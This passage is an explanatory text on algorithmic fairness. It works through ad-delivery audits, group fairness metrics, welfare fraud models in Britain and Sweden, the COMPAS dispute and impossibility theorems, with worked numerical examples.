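Suppose an employer bids €1 per click for a job advert, and the platform predicts that 3 percent of men and 2 percent of women will click. The platform expects to earn 3 cents from showing the advert to a man and 2 cents from showing it to a woman. If a rival advert would earn 2.5 cents from either, every man sees the job advert and no woman does. A difference of one percentage point in predicted click rates excludes even the women who would have clicked, and the platform collects no new evidence about how women respond to the advert.

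In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought Facebook adverts with the same targeting and budget and compared who saw them. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 85 percent female for supermarket cashier adverts, 75 percent Black for taxi job adverts, and 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber job adverts. Housing adverts also reached different racial groups depending on their content.

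The team then made the pictures in some adverts almost completely transparent, so that people could not see them but software could still detect them. Delivery was still skewed in similar ways. Users could not have caused this by reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software must itself have been predicting relevance from the images.

The price of reaching people can also skew who sees an advert. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an advert for science and technology careers in 191 countries, and over 20 percent more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click, but they were more expensive to reach because other advertisers were competing for their attention. A system set up to save money therefore showed the advert to more men.

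Men and women may also be shown different job ads because their qualifications differ. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) accounted for this by comparing ads for pairs of jobs that had similar requirements but employed different proportions of men and women, such as delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart. The study found differences in delivery by sex that qualifications could not explain on Facebook, but not on LinkedIn.

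In 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Department of Justice. It paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a system that compares the people who see a housing advert with the target audience, then adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. The system estimates ethnicity partly from surnames and neighbourhoods, as described earlier. Meta had until the end of 2023 to reduce the difference to 10 percent or less, by sex for 91.7 percent of the covered adverts and by estimated ethnicity for 81 percent. It also extended the system to American job and credit adverts.

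Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the changes Meta made under a settlement reduced differences between groups in who was shown adverts, but raised the cost of reaching each person. The settlement counted how often each group saw adverts, not how many different people in the group saw them, and Meta could meet the target by showing an advert less often to the favoured group. The researchers tested an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

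European equality bodies have since reached similar conclusions about job adverts. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex because its algorithm showed adverts for stereotypically male jobs mainly to men and adverts for stereotypically female jobs mainly to women. In October 2025, France's national equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex, which Meta disputed. Neither body can force Meta to change its system, but people can use their findings in court.

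## Measures that compare groups

As with Meta's adverts, the result of auditing a risk score depends on what the auditor counts. The agency in the worked example flags 10 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, which looks unequal. But its flags look equally accurate for both groups, because half of the people flagged in each had received too much money.

### Four rates from the same counts

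The agency's counts of correct flags, wrong flags and missed overpayments give four common measures, each with a different set of people as its denominator.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B | Criterion that requires equality |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged ÷ everyone | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% | Demographic parity |
| True positive rate | Correctly flagged ÷ all overpaid | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% | 100 ÷ 200 = 50% | Equal opportunity |
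| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all not overpaid | 50 ÷ 900 = 5.6% | 100 ÷ 800 = 12.5% | Equalised odds, which also requires equal true positive rates |
| Predictive value | Correctly flagged ÷ all flagged | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% | 100 ÷ 200 = 50% | Predictive parity |

Statisticians write these rates as conditional probabilities. If F means flagged, O means overpaid and G is the person's group, the selection rate is P(F | G), the true positive rate P(F | O, G), the false positive rate P(F | not O, G) and the predictive value P(O | F, G). The true positive rate is easy to confuse with the predictive value because both are based on the number of people correctly flagged. The true positive rate is the share of overpaid people the agency flags, while the predictive value is how often the agency is right about the people it flags.

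Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They had desirable outcomes in mind, such as repaying a loan, so equal opportunity protected borrowers who would repay. In fraud detection, the predicted outcome is an overpayment, so an equal true positive rate means only that overpaid people are equally likely to be flagged in both groups. To protect honest claimants in the same way, the agency would need equal false positive rates.

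### Whose complaint each criterion answers

Demographic parity addresses the complaint that officials investigate people in B twice as often as people in A. The agency can measure it without knowing who was overpaid, which helps when the records are unreliable. But the agency could also satisfy it by flagging another 100 people in A at random. Only about 6 of them would have an overpayment, the other 94 would be checked needlessly, and nobody in B would be better off.

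Equal opportunity addresses the complaint of a qualified applicant whose group has a lower chance of getting the job or loan. In fraud detection, the person complaining would be someone caught committing fraud while similar people in the other group got away. The agency in the example satisfies this criterion exactly, yet an honest claimant in group B is more than twice as likely to be checked as one in group A.

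That honest claimant would want equalised odds. Suppose the agency changed its model to flag 50 percent of overpaid people and 10 percent of everyone else in both groups. The model would then flag 140 people in A, of whom 90 (64 percent) had no overpayment, and 180 in B, of whom 80 (44 percent) had none. If the agency stopped benefits for everyone flagged, it would have a much weaker reason for doing so in A. When base rates differ, a model generally cannot satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity.

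Predictive parity addresses the complaint that flags are less reliable for one group than for another. Lighthouse Reports observes that governments often prefer measures of the reliability of predictions, while civil rights groups tend to look at who gets investigated. An agency could achieve predictive parity by flagging 10 people in A, 5 of them overpaid, while still flagging 200 in B, 100 of them overpaid. The predictive value would be 50 percent in both groups, but the agency would check people in B 20 times as often and miss 95 of the 100 overpaid people in A.

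### Calibration

For the four rates, a score counts only as flagged or not flagged. Calibration uses the whole score and requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in both groups. Suppose the agency's score has three levels, and the agency flags only people at the highest level.

| Score | Overpaid in group A | Overpaid in group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | 50 of 100 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
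| Medium | 33 of 220 (15%) | 96 of 640 (15%) |
| Low | 17 of 680 (2.5%) | 4 of 160 (2.5%) |

This score is calibrated. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure departures from calibration at each score *z* as a difference:

miscalibration at *z* = P(O | *z*, B) − P(O | *z*, A)

Here the difference is zero at every level. If it were not, people with the same score would have different actual risks depending on their group, and decisions based on the score would be less justified for one group. Officials would then have a reason to consider group membership as well as the score.

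A calibrated score can still be crude. If the agency gave everyone in A a score of 10 percent and everyone in B a score of 20 percent, each score would match its group's base rate. With a threshold of 15 percent, the agency would investigate everyone in B and nobody in A. Calibration also depends on the label. The American health score, for example, was roughly calibrated for cost but not for illness.

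Elzayn and Goldin also compare the average scores of people with the same true outcome, a version of equalised odds that needs no threshold. In the example, people without an overpayment have an average score of 7.7 percent in A and 16.9 percent in B. Among overpaid people, the averages are much closer, at about 30 and 32 percent. Elzayn and Goldin argue that auditors should report the size of such gaps instead of a pass or fail, because a larger gap is a more serious problem.

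### The four-fifths ratio

Many auditors want a rule for how much inequality is too much. The best-known one comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which US federal agencies issued in 1978. If an employer selected one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate, the agencies would generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hired 30 percent of white applicants and 21 percent of Black applicants would have a ratio of 0.7 and fail the test. The agencies meant this as a rule of thumb for enforcement, not as a definition of discrimination.

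The result depends on whether an auditor compares the shares of people flagged or the shares left alone. The agency in the example flags 10 percent of A and 20 percent of B, so the ratio is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, which fails. It leaves alone 90 percent of A and 80 percent of B, and that ratio is 80 ÷ 90 = 0.89, which passes.

The guidelines concerned jobs, where selection benefits the applicant, so the closest equivalent for fraud checks would be to compare the shares of people who are not checked. But an agency that checks few people would almost always pass that test. If it checked 1 percent of one group and 10 percent of another, the ratio would be 90 ÷ 99 = 0.91. Comparing the shares of people who are checked is more informative when the complaint is about being checked, although two very small rates can also produce a large ratio.

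### Chance and combined traits

A ratio does not show whether a difference could be due to chance. If each group had 50 people and the agency flagged 5 in A and 10 in B, the ratio would still be 0.5. Even if the model treated the groups alike, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. With 1,000 people in each group and the same flagging rates, it would arise less than one time in a million.

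Very large samples have the opposite problem. If the agency flagged 10 percent of a million people in one group and 10.2 percent of a million in another, the difference would be statistically significant but might be too small to matter. An auditor therefore needs both the size of the difference and a measure of its uncertainty. The uncertainty also varies between measures because they are calculated from different numbers of people. In the worked example, the predictive values come from 100 and 200 people, while the false positive rates come from 900 and 800.

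Equal rates for single traits can hide unequal treatment of people who combine them. Suppose groups A and B each contain 500 men and 500 women, and a model flags 120 women and 30 men in A, but 30 women and 120 men in B. It flags 15 percent of each group and 15 percent of each sex, but 24 percent of the women in A and 6 percent of the women in B.

Checking every combination of protected traits soon becomes impractical. If each of the nine traits protected in Britain had only two values, there would be 512 combinations, some with hardly anyone in them. An auditor who tested all of them at the usual 5 percent significance level would expect about 26 false alarms even if the model treated everyone alike.

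### Britain's benefit advances

DWP used two of these measures in its assessment of the Universal Credit advances model. It compared groups' selection rates, which it called "risking disparity". It also compared their predictive values, counting a flag as correct if staff refused payment, and called this "outcome disparity". The department divided each group's rate by that of the largest group, and called a ratio "notable" if it was below 0.80 or above 1.25. It thus applied the four-fifths rule to the people the model flagged rather than those it did not. It also calculated 95 percent confidence intervals.

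| Group | Compared with | Ratio of referral rates | Ratio of correct referrals |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

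All the differences were statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals. The model also referred people aged 66 and over 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but the older group made up only 0.1 percent of the data.

The department considered a result good if both ratios were above 1 or both were below 1. People aged 55 to 65 failed this test, because they had more referrals but fewer of these were correct, and the department conceded that the model was not working as well as expected. Couples passed, because both of their ratios were below 1. That seems too generous, because a referral was only about a quarter as likely to be correct for a couple as for a single claimant. Couples therefore had a strong complaint under predictive parity.

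The assessment gives no true or false positive rates, which would require estimates of fraud among the requests that the model did not refer. The published ratios still allow a rough inference about nationality. Non-UK nationals had 2.27 times as many referrals per request as UK nationals, and about the same share of those referrals were wrong, so wrong referrals per request were also more than twice as common. If fraud is rare, as the department's estimates suggest, the false positive rate was higher by about the same factor. The model therefore came close to predictive parity for nationality but probably violated equalised odds.

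The assessment could not cover combinations of protected traits because age was the only one with enough data. The department requires answers from at least 70 percent of claimants. Even better records might not have made such an assessment possible, because staff rejected only about 7,000 of the model's referrals in three years, according to Schofield.

An earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the department blacked out details such as which age groups were affected, and had not analysed race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning. The department then promised to publish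 its bias analysis, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

The department's main defence is that an employee always makes the decision. It adds that requests the model refers and staff then approve are typically delayed by one day. It also argues that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request can resemble honest requests from a group the fraudster does not belong to. This may explain a disparity even if the group does not commit more fraud, but its honest members still face more checks.

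In July 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions wrote to the committee about how effective the model was (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). That October, an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. In its answer, published by UK Parliament, the department gave no rates and denied using AI for direct fraud referrals.

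### Sweden's parental benefit

Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet could calculate more measures for a Swedish model because they had the results of random checks. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used the model to select applications for a benefit that pays parents who stay at home with a sick child. The agency refused to release the data, but its supervisory authority had a copy and handed it over. The file covered 6,129 people the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

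The reporters used the random sample to estimate each group's size and how often its members made mistakes. They could then estimate how many people without mistakes the model had not flagged, which they needed to calculate the false positive rate. The table shows the rate for the first group divided by the rate for the second.

| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Predictive value |
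|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women and men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree and degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

To check whether chance could explain the differences, the reporters drew 10,000 new samples from the data and counted how often a difference changed direction.

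Whether people with a foreign or a Swedish background were worse off depends on the measure. Among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those with a Swedish background. But when the model flagged someone with a Swedish background, it was more often wrong. Women were worse off than men on all three measures, although the random sample did not show that they made more mistakes. This is the audit's strongest evidence of unfairness, but a sample of about 590 women and 460 men could miss a small difference. If around a fifth of applications contained a mistake, the margin of error for the difference between women and men would be about 5 percentage points.

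The reporters also compared each group's share of the people flagged with its share of the people in the random sample who had made mistakes. By this test, too, the model unfairly burdened women, people with a foreign background, people without a degree and people on lower incomes.

The four-fifths ratio would not have revealed these disparities if the reporters had calculated it from the applicants who were not flagged. The model flagged only about 0.5 percent of roughly 978,000 applicants. If it flagged 0.4 percent of men and 0.6 percent of women, the ratio of the unflagged shares would be 0.998, well above the 0.8 threshold, even though women would be flagged 1.5 times as often as men.

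The agency had since designed its own fairness test. A group fails the first step if its share of the people flagged is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. The agency applies the second step only to groups that fail the first. It compares the group's share of all flags with its share of correct flags, and the group fails if they differ by more than 10 percentage points. If a group fails both steps, the legal department decides whether the agency can still use the model.

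When the reporters applied this test to the 2017 data, the model passed. Only one group, people with a university degree, failed the first step, because its share had halved, and it passed the second. The limits are very loose. Men made up about 44 percent of the random sample, so the model could pass even if 77 percent of the people it flagged were women.

The agency did not dispute the reporters' analysis. It replied that its models were more accurate than random selection and that a wrongful selection was not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always made the final decision. It refused to release newer data or the results of its own fairness test. The reporters never saw the model or its inputs, so they could not explain the disparities. They also could not link the separate files they received for each trait, so they could not check, for example, whether women with a foreign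 background fared worst.

Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that the agency had used such systems despite objections from regulators and its own data protection officer. The Swedish data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model during the inspection. In November 2025 the authority closed the case because the system was no longer in use. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had stopped so that it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. It also said it had no plans to bring the model back, because employers now send it absence data, which it expects to be fairly accurate.

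## Why the group measures conflict

In the Swedish data, people with a foreign background were worse off by one measure and people with a Swedish background by another. A similar conflict had already made algorithmic fairness a public issue in 2016, when journalists and a software company argued over a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Within a year, researchers proved that no realistic score could have satisfied both sides.

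### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool made by Northpointe. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Each defendant answers a questionnaire and gets a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with their arrest records over the following two years. It treated every score above 4 as "higher risk" and a new arrest as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets, some violations of local ordinances and arrests for missing a court hearing.

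| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arrested again, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Arrested again, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Not arrested again, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Not arrested again, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (reoffenders rated low risk) | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

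ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were more often rated low risk than Black defendants who did. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's own counts support this, and the rating was even slightly more reliable for Black defendants. Both sides had their numbers right, but ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later reoffended and compared their ratings, whereas Northpointe grouped them by rating and compared how often they reoffended.

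Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the gap in false positives. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) looked only at defendants who were not arrested again. The odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. She also showed that if a court added 12 months to the sentence of everyone rated higher risk, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average about 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not.

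### One equation behind both findings

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are linked by simple arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, of whom *pN* have the predicted outcome. The number of correct flags is *pN* times the true positive rate. If PPV is the predictive value, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

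false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

In the worked example, the benefit agency's model has a predictive value of 50 percent and a true positive rate of 50 percent in both groups. The false positive rate is therefore 0.1/0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 5.6 percent in group A and 0.2/0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent in group B. The entire gap comes from the difference in base rates. The equation would also hold if officials had picked the names by hand.

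Suppose the agency also requires a false positive rate of 5.6 percent in B. It may then wrongly flag only 44 people there instead of 100. If it still catches 100 of the 200 overpaid people, the predictive value in B rises to 100 ÷ 144, or 69 percent. Honest people in B are better off, but a flag is now much weaker evidence against someone in A than against someone in B. If the agency instead keeps the predictive value in B at 50 percent, it can make only 44 correct flags and misses 156 of the 200 overpayments. The agency also can't solve the problem by raising the false positive rate in A to B's original 12.5 percent. It would then wrongly flag about 112 people in A and need as many correct flags for a predictive value of 50 percent, but only 100 people in A were overpaid.

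The COMPAS figures fit the same equation. Black defendants' false positive rate was 1.9 times that of white defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.6. The score also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders, which contributes another factor of 1.4, and its slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants lowers the ratio a little. So the base rates alone did not determine the size of the gap. But Chouldechova calculated that closing it while keeping the predictive value equal would have required the score to miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 percent.

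Moving a shared threshold does not close the gap in error rates either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) computes the error rates of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent, and the gap remains at every threshold.

### The theorem for scores

COMPAS produces a score, and courts can use it without any cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for this case. They considered three conditions:

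- The score is calibrated within each group, so that 30 percent of the people with a score of 30 percent have the outcome, whichever group they belong to.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the outcome. In group A, the scores of all 1,000 people must add up to 100, and in B to 200. Let *x* be the average score of people who were not overpaid and *y* the average score of those who were:

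A: 900*x* + 100*y* = 100, so *y* = 1 − 9*x*

B: 800*x* + 200*y* = 200, so *y* = 1 − 4*x*

The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. The two lines meet only where *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means that every honest person scores 0 and every overpaid person scores 100 percent. With equal base rates the lines would coincide, and the groups could share any point on them, though they could also fall at different points. One way to guarantee that they share a point is to give everyone the same score, but that score would be useless for telling honest people from overpaid ones.

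The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgement, whether or not the method uses group membership. Under an approximate version of the theorem, a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

### How much unfairness there is to distribute

The theorem leaves open how large the violations have to be. Elzayn and Goldin answer this with what they call an accounting identity. They add up the gap in calibration and the two gaps in average scores, giving more weight to gaps that affect many people and categories in which both groups are well represented. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total is fixed:

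total unfairness = mean squared error × (B's share of people with the outcome − B's share of people without it)

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the scores and the outcomes, which are counted as 1 or 0. It is 0.103 for the three-level score from the worked example. Group B makes up 66.7 percent of overpaid people and 47.1 percent of the others, a difference of 19.6 percentage points, so the total is 0.103 × 0.196, or about 0.020. Because the score is calibrated, miscalibration adds nothing to this total. About 97 percent of it comes from the gap between the groups' average scores among people who were not overpaid.

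An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only move unfairness from one measure to another, while one that reduces accuracy also increases total unfairness. Elzayn and Goldin tested this on the COMPAS data with standard correction methods. The methods that narrowed one gap tended to widen another and raise the total. The best way to reduce the total is to make predictions more accurate.

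The identity covers only two groups at a time and assumes that the score is calibrated for the two combined. Gaps in opposite directions also cancel out, so the total can be small even when both gaps are large. The conflict also depends partly on predicting a yes-or-no outcome. If the outcome is an amount, such as how much an agency overpaid, Elzayn and Goldin show that a score can be calibrated and balanced even though the groups' averages differ and the predictions are imperfect. Their example is contrived, however, because group membership depends on the outcome only through the one fact that the score uses.

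### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds in a similar way. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security. Their result amounts to a simple formula. If a model has the same true and false positive rates in both groups, then

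gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The agency's alternative model, which flagged 50 percent of overpaid people and 10 percent of honest people in each group, selected 14 percent of A and 18 percent of B. The gap of 4 percentage points is the 10-point difference in base rates multiplied by 0.4, the difference between the two flagging rates. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the model flags honest and overpaid people equally often, which is no better than selecting people at random.

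The analysis assumes two groups, a yes-or-no outcome and reliable knowledge of each person's true outcome. Agencies usually lack that knowledge, so auditors often use selection rates instead. Bargh and colleagues point out that Algorithm Audit's study of DUO's student grant checks tested demographic parity by comparing each group's share of the selected students with its share of all students. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights calls for the same comparison in its guidance on risk profiling. Bargh and colleagues warn that groups can have equal selection rates but unequal error rates, or the reverse.

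The warning is correct, but it does little for DUO, which had no reliable evidence that base rates differed.

### Why no list of criteria is complete

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) argue more broadly in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. They picture the difference between two groups' data as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, and the model satisfies the criterion if that distance is zero. Any finite list leaves some directions unmeasured. If the groups differ at all and the model passes every test on the list, the arrow must extend in an unmeasured direction, where a further criterion could detect the difference. This holds even when base rates are equal.

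How much this matters depends on the definition of unfairness. In the theorem, any difference between the groups' characteristics counts as unfair, even if nobody has reason to care about the criterion that detects it. An auditor can still find out whether honest claimants in both groups face the same risk of a check. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that a limited family of criteria can be certified with a limited number of tests. In their experiment on the COMPAS data, the unfairness that remained after only two criteria was too small to measure, but those criteria were chosen to be mathematically optimal and are not ones a court or regulator would use.

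The paper also strengthens the older results. It considers three standards: scores have the same distribution in both groups, scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and each score means the same thing in both groups. When base rates differ, a score can meet two of these standards only if it is useless or perfect, and no score can meet the first and third together.

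### Settling for small gaps

Exact equality is a demanding standard, and few people would object to a difference of one percentage point. Elzayn and Goldin cite a 2023 study by Bell and colleagues, who found that models can often satisfy several criteria at once if auditors tolerate small violations, and that this gets easier as models improve.

In the worked example, the agency might raise the threshold for B until it flags 90 overpaid people and 64 others. The false positive rate would then be 8 percent in B and 5.6 percent in A, the true positive rate 45 percent in B and 50 percent in A, and the predictive value 58 percent in B and 50 percent in A. The groups would no longer be equal on any of these measures, but the gap in false positive rates would shrink from 6.9 percentage points to 2.4. Whether a real score allows such a compromise depends on how well it separates overpaid people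 from the rest. Using separate thresholds for the two groups also raises legal problems.

This does not contradict the approximate theorem, which concerns violations that shrink towards zero. It may be possible to keep the gaps to a few points even when it is impossible to keep them to a tenth of a point. But when base rates differ as much as they do in the COMPAS data, the remaining gaps are not small. If Black defendants had had the same true and false positive rates as white defendants, the predictive values would have been about 70 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants.

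### Error rates and the distribution of risk

A more fundamental objection is that unequal error rates may not indicate unfair treatment. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group as well as on the decision-maker's rule. In a hypothetical example, an agency knows the exact risk of everyone in two groups, G and H, of 1,000 people each, and flags anyone whose risk is above 25 percent.

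| | Group G | Group H |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lower-risk people | 500 at 10% | 800 at 15% |
| Higher-risk people | 500 at 30% | 200 at 40% |
| Base rate | 20% | 20% |
| Wrongly flagged | 350 | 120 |
| Missed | 50 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 44% | 15% |
| Predictive value | 30% | 40% |

The base rates are equal, the risks are accurate and the rule is the same for everyone, yet an honest person in G is almost three times as likely to be flagged as one in H. The predictive values differ too. Researchers call this infra-marginality. The rates average over everyone above the threshold, however far above it they are, while the fairness of the rule depends on how it treats people near the threshold. To equalise the error rates, the agency would have to ignore people in G with a risk of 30 percent or flag people in H with a risk of 15 percent. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*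 (2017) demonstrates infra-marginality in a similar way, using simulated groups of equal average risk.

False positive rates can also fall for bad reasons. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) notes that police could lower the rate by arresting more innocent people whom the score then rates as low risk. If police in Broward County had arrested another 1,000 Black people who fit this description, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45 to 29 percent, without helping any of the 805 who were wrongly rated higher risk.

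Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody. This may require using a protected trait. Women tend to reoffend less than men with similar records, so a score that leaves out sex overstates women's risk. Wisconsin therefore uses separate tools for women and men. ProPublica found the same problem in Broward County, where 47.5 percent of women rated high risk reoffended, compared with 61.2 percent of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

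They do not think calibration is enough, however, because a bank could redline using a calibrated score based on neighbourhoods alone. The case for a single threshold therefore depends on whether the risk estimates use the relevant information about each person, which an outsider often cannot check.

### Whether only calibration matters

The philosopher Brian Hedden took the argument further with a thought experiment about coins. Each person holds a coin with a known bias and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. In the first room, 12 people have coins that land heads 75 percent of the time, and 8 have coins that land heads 12.5 percent of the time. In the second, 10 people have 60 percent coins and 10 have 40 percent coins. An algorithm reads each coin's bias and predicts heads if the chance of heads is above 50 percent.

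On average, half of the coins in each room land heads. But the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 30 percent of the coins that land tails in the first room and 40 percent in the second. When it predicts heads, it is right 75 percent of the time in the first room and 60 percent in the second. It seems absurd to call the algorithm unfair to the second room, because it treats every coin by the same rule and nobody could predict better. Hedden concludes that none of the usual group criteria is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration. He allows that violating the others may still be evidence that something is wrong.

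Critics accept that the coin case shows the criteria are not necessary for every possible system. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they argue that the case does not apply to most automated decision systems in use, and that the criteria may still be necessary for some of them. The coin case leaves out much of what people complain about. Its algorithm knows the true chances, the rooms have no history, and a wrong prediction harms nobody. A benefit agency works with estimates from flawed records, and a family can lose its income because of a mistake.

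Others doubt that calibration deserves its special status. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not consider ordinary hiring unfairly biased just because it is uncalibrated, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be judged differently.

In a 2020 article, *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended the use of error rates to assess fairness. She argues that predictive value concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness concerns how to treat people. A decision-maker has to judge how many innocent people it is acceptable to burden to catch one more guilty person. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, the difference suggests, but does not prove, that the decision-maker cares less about mistakes that harm one of them. COMPAS made 1.5 false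 positives for every false negative among Black defendants, but 0.76 among white defendants. The agency in the worked example would pass Hellman's test despite its unequal false positive rates, because it makes one false positive for every false negative in both groups.

Infra-marginality weakens this argument too. In groups G and H, the ratios are 7 to 1 and 1 to 1, although the agency weighs the two kinds of mistake the same way for everyone. Unequal ratios are a good reason to ask how an agency set its threshold and what it knew about each person, but the answers could show that the agency did nothing wrong.

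The choice between measures also depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended, and calibration for a medical score that a doctor interprets using a single threshold. For a screening test that only leads to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most.

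### If the base rates are wrong

All these results apply to recorded outcomes, so they cannot justify a disparity if the records are wrong. Suppose that officials misread 100 of the 200 cases recorded as overpaid in B, and that the model flagged 50 of the misread cases and 50 of the correctly recorded ones. The true base rate is then 10 percent in both groups. Of the 200 people flagged in B, only 50 were overpaid, so the predictive value is 25 percent instead of 50. The false positive rate is actually 150 ÷ 900, or 17 percent, three times the rate in A. The agency could no longer attribute the gap to different base rates, and the predictive parity it had cited in its defence would not exist.

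This doubt applies to COMPAS because an arrest is not the same as an offence. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some defendants recorded as not reoffending probably had. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates will exaggerate a real difference between groups or show one that doesn't exist. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider this likely for minor drug offences, and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead, which are thought to be less distorted.

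ProPublica also made a simpler error in its data by applying its two-year cut-off only to people without a new arrest. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica's case relied on, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among those who did not. But it does affect predictive values. By Chouldechova's equation, correcting the error would lower the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended from 61 to about 52 percent.

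Making the recorded base rates equal does not solve the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had the same base rate. The groups then appeared equal on the usual measures. But when the researchers checked the result against data from audit studies, which test employers with matched applications, a disparity of about 10 percent remained.

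## Fairness to individuals and causal tests of discrimination

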